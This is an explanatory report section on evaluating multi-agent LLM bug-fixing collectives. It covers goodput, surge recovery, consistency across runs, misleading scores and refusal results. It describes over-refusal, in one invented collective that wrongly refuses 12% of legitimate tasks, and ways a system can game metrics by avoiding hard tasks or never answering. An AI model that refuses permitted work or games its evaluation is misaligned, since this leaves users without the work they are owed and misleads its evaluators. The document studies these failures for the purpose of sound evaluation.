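| Goodput at normal load (tasks per hour) | At least 42 | 48.0 (46.6–49.4) | 46.0 (44.6–47.4) |
| Load at which the backlog grows (reports per minute) | At least 1.25 | 1.32 (1.28–1.36) | 1.40 (1.36–1.44) |
| Surge runs that did not recover | At most 20% | 85% (64–95%) | 0% (0–16%) |
| Stalled tasks at normal load | At most 4% | 2.0% (1.3–2.7%) | 2.4% (1.7–3.1%) |
| Attempts per report after the surge, relative to 40 | At most 1.25 | 2.10 (1.90–2.30) | 1.10 (1.06–1.14) |
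| Harmful tasks | At most 1.5% | 0% (0–1.0%) | 0.25% (0–1.4%) |
| **Decision** | | **Fails** | **Passes** |

Configuration 1 has slightly better figures for goodput, stalls and harm, so a test at normal load would probably have favoured it. But it recovered from only 3 of 20 surges. The high number of attempts after the surge suggests that retries kept the server overloaded. The company could check this by repeating the surge with retries switched off.

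Configuration 2 loses about two repairs an hour, perhaps because some difficult bugs use up their budget. Although it passed with 20 recoveries out of 20, it could still fail to recover from one surge in seven. If such surges happen every week, the company might want a stricter limit and more runs.

### Run-to-run consistency

A goodput of 46 tasks per hour doesn't show whether the collective can repair the same bugs every time. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this consistency with teams of one to seven agents on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. They ran each configuration three to five times and, among the tasks it solved at least once, counted those it solved in every run.

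| Agents | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Solved every time, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, GPT-5-nano | Solved every time, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 42% | 9.7% | 11% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 46% | 9.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 36% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 7 | 31.5% | 46% | 10.5% | 5% |

A single agent with GPT-5-mini solved about 26 tasks per run. Over three runs it solved 38 different tasks at least once, but only about 16 of them every time. Adding agents did not reliably help, even when some had the job of testing and approving the work. Sander and colleagues think this is probably because later agents accept how earlier ones framed the problem, but they did not test this explanation. Both models are also small, so stronger ones may be more consistent. Measured consistency tends to fall as the number of runs grows, so evaluators should compare systems over the same number of runs.

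A collective that succeeds only some of the time is still useful if a reliable check can recognise a correct repair, because it can then try again. Retrying adds load, however. If the bug-fixing collective reran the 14 reports per hour that it fails to repair in time, utilisation would rise from 0.67 to about 0.82.

### How scores can mislead

A system can easily improve its score by avoiding hard tasks. In simulations, Lu and colleagues gave stronger priority to sessions that needed little cache space. Goodput rose by 7–33%, but the 99th percentile of waiting times for new sessions rose by 19–43%. That may be a sensible trade, but goodput alone doesn't show the longer waits. The evaluator can group the tasks by difficulty before the test, for example by how many calls a reference system needed, and then publish goodput for each group, counting rejected tasks as failures in their group.

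A generous deadline has a similar effect. In run A, the first of the three runs compared earlier, goodput was 36 tasks per hour with a 20-minute deadline. With a 60-minute deadline, its twelve late repairs could also count, raising goodput to 43, above the company's limit. Time limits can also change which system looks best. In the study by Sander and colleagues, the number of GPT-5-mini tasks per run that hit the time limit rose from about 3 with one agent to 50 with seven. The remedy is to fix the deadline in advance and publish the survival curve, so readers can see the result at other deadlines.

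As in the surge example, an evaluator can mistake retries for extra demand and count answers that no agent is waiting for as extra output. To avoid these errors, the evaluator counts only answers that reach an agent in time and splits the reported offered load into new work from outside and work the system creates for itself.

Results can also leave out work that is still waiting to enter the system. Lu and colleagues simulated a long overload with ThunderAgent, a scheduler that holds back new sessions until there is room. Once it admitted a session, the first part of an answer came within 3.1 seconds in 90% of cases, but goodput was only 84 sessions per hour. The researchers' own scheduler had a corresponding delay of 11 seconds and a goodput of 769 sessions per hour. Timing each task from its planned arrival would include the wait. The number of tasks the load generator sent should also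 equal the number with a recorded outcome plus the number unfinished, or some tasks are missing from the results.

Harm figures have the opposite problem, because a system that does nothing causes no harm. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) recommends reporting the share of requests a system answers alongside its errors, since a system could avoid all errors by never answering. If the bug-fixing collective ignored a random half of its bug reports, harm per report received would halve, although each attempted repair would be as risky as before. Reporting harm per attempted task as well would show this.

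Zhang also recommends testing the checks themselves by injecting faults. For example, the evaluator could submit 50 repairs known to be wrong. If the hidden tests catch 45, they miss about one wrong repair in ten, and the reported goodput is probably too high.

### What carries over to another deployment

A test result applies only to the combination of models, instructions, tools, server settings and load that was tested. In DPBench, for example, three rounds of messages were enough to stop one model's deadlocks. Results also depend on hardware. On four H200 GPUs, the scheduler that Lu and colleagues built achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the goodput of the best existing one. On two H100 GPUs it had almost no advantage (56.7 sessions per hour against 55.3), because the bottleneck had shifted from the cache to generating answers.

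The causes of failure transfer better than the numbers. A company that learns that retries can keep a server overloaded should look for that problem in every deployment, but has to measure again how large a surge triggers it. How much to retest depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or instructions | All, including refusal tests |
| Tools or permissions | Live runs at normal load, harm tests and injected faults |
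| Server hardware or settings | Capacity and surge tests, mostly with replayed sessions |
| Timeouts or retry rules | Surge tests |
| Expected load | Goodput, margin and surge tests at the new load |

Zhang points out that a model hosted by another company can also change while its name stays the same. Repeating a short set of tests every week or so would help detect such changes.

A simulator can replace some hardware runs, but only for quantities it has predicted accurately on runs not used to calibrate it. Lu and colleagues checked theirs against 13 such runs. Its predicted goodput was within 12% of the measured value in all six Terminal-Bench runs. On SWE-bench Pro, it overestimated goodput by a factor of 2.6 for one scheduler and by 33% and 37% for two others. Accurate goodput predictions also didn't guarantee accurate delay predictions. In a comparison on H100 GPUs, the simulator's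 predicted goodput was within 3% of the measured value, but it predicted that 0.5% of sessions would generate answers too slowly under the researchers' scheduler, when 13.6% did.

A simulator can only show that a system meets a limit if its error is smaller than the gap between its prediction and the limit. If it predicts 46 tasks per hour but may be 12% too high, the true value could be 41, below the company's limit of 42. The company would need a hardware test to decide. Simulation is more useful for choosing which loads to test, or for estimating results at loads between two measured ones. A simulator of the server also can't predict wrong repairs, deadlocks between agents or harmful actions, because it doesn't simulate the agents' decisions.

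### Reporting refusals and system results together

Refusal results belong in the same test report, but in separate columns. The table adds two more invented collectives. One is configuration 2 with a model that rarely refuses, and the other is configuration 1 with an older model.

| Collective | Harmful requests declined | Legitimate tasks wrongly refused | Goodput (tasks per hour) | Surges recovered from |
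|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration 2 | 98% | 2% | 46 | 20 of 20 |
| Configuration 1 | 98% | 2% | 48 | 3 of 20 |
| Configuration 2, rarely refusing model | 60% | 0% | 47 | 20 of 20 |
| Configuration 1, older model | 60% | 12% | 31 | 1 of 20 |

Configuration 2 does well on both kinds of test. Configuration 1 has the same refusal results because it uses the same models and instructions, so no refusal test could have revealed that it collapses after a surge. Configuration 1 needs better control of retries, and more safety training for its models wouldn't help.

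The collective whose model rarely refuses requests repairs bugs reliably, but it would also carry out many harmful requests, and extra servers won't change that. The company could choose another model, or restrict who can send the collective tasks and what its tools can do.

The last collective fails both kinds of test, and the failures are partly connected. It wrongly refuses 12% of legitimate tasks, which blocks about seven bug reports an hour and accounts for nearly half of the goodput gap between it and configuration 2. A better model might therefore improve both the refusal results and goodput, but the company would still have to fix the retries.
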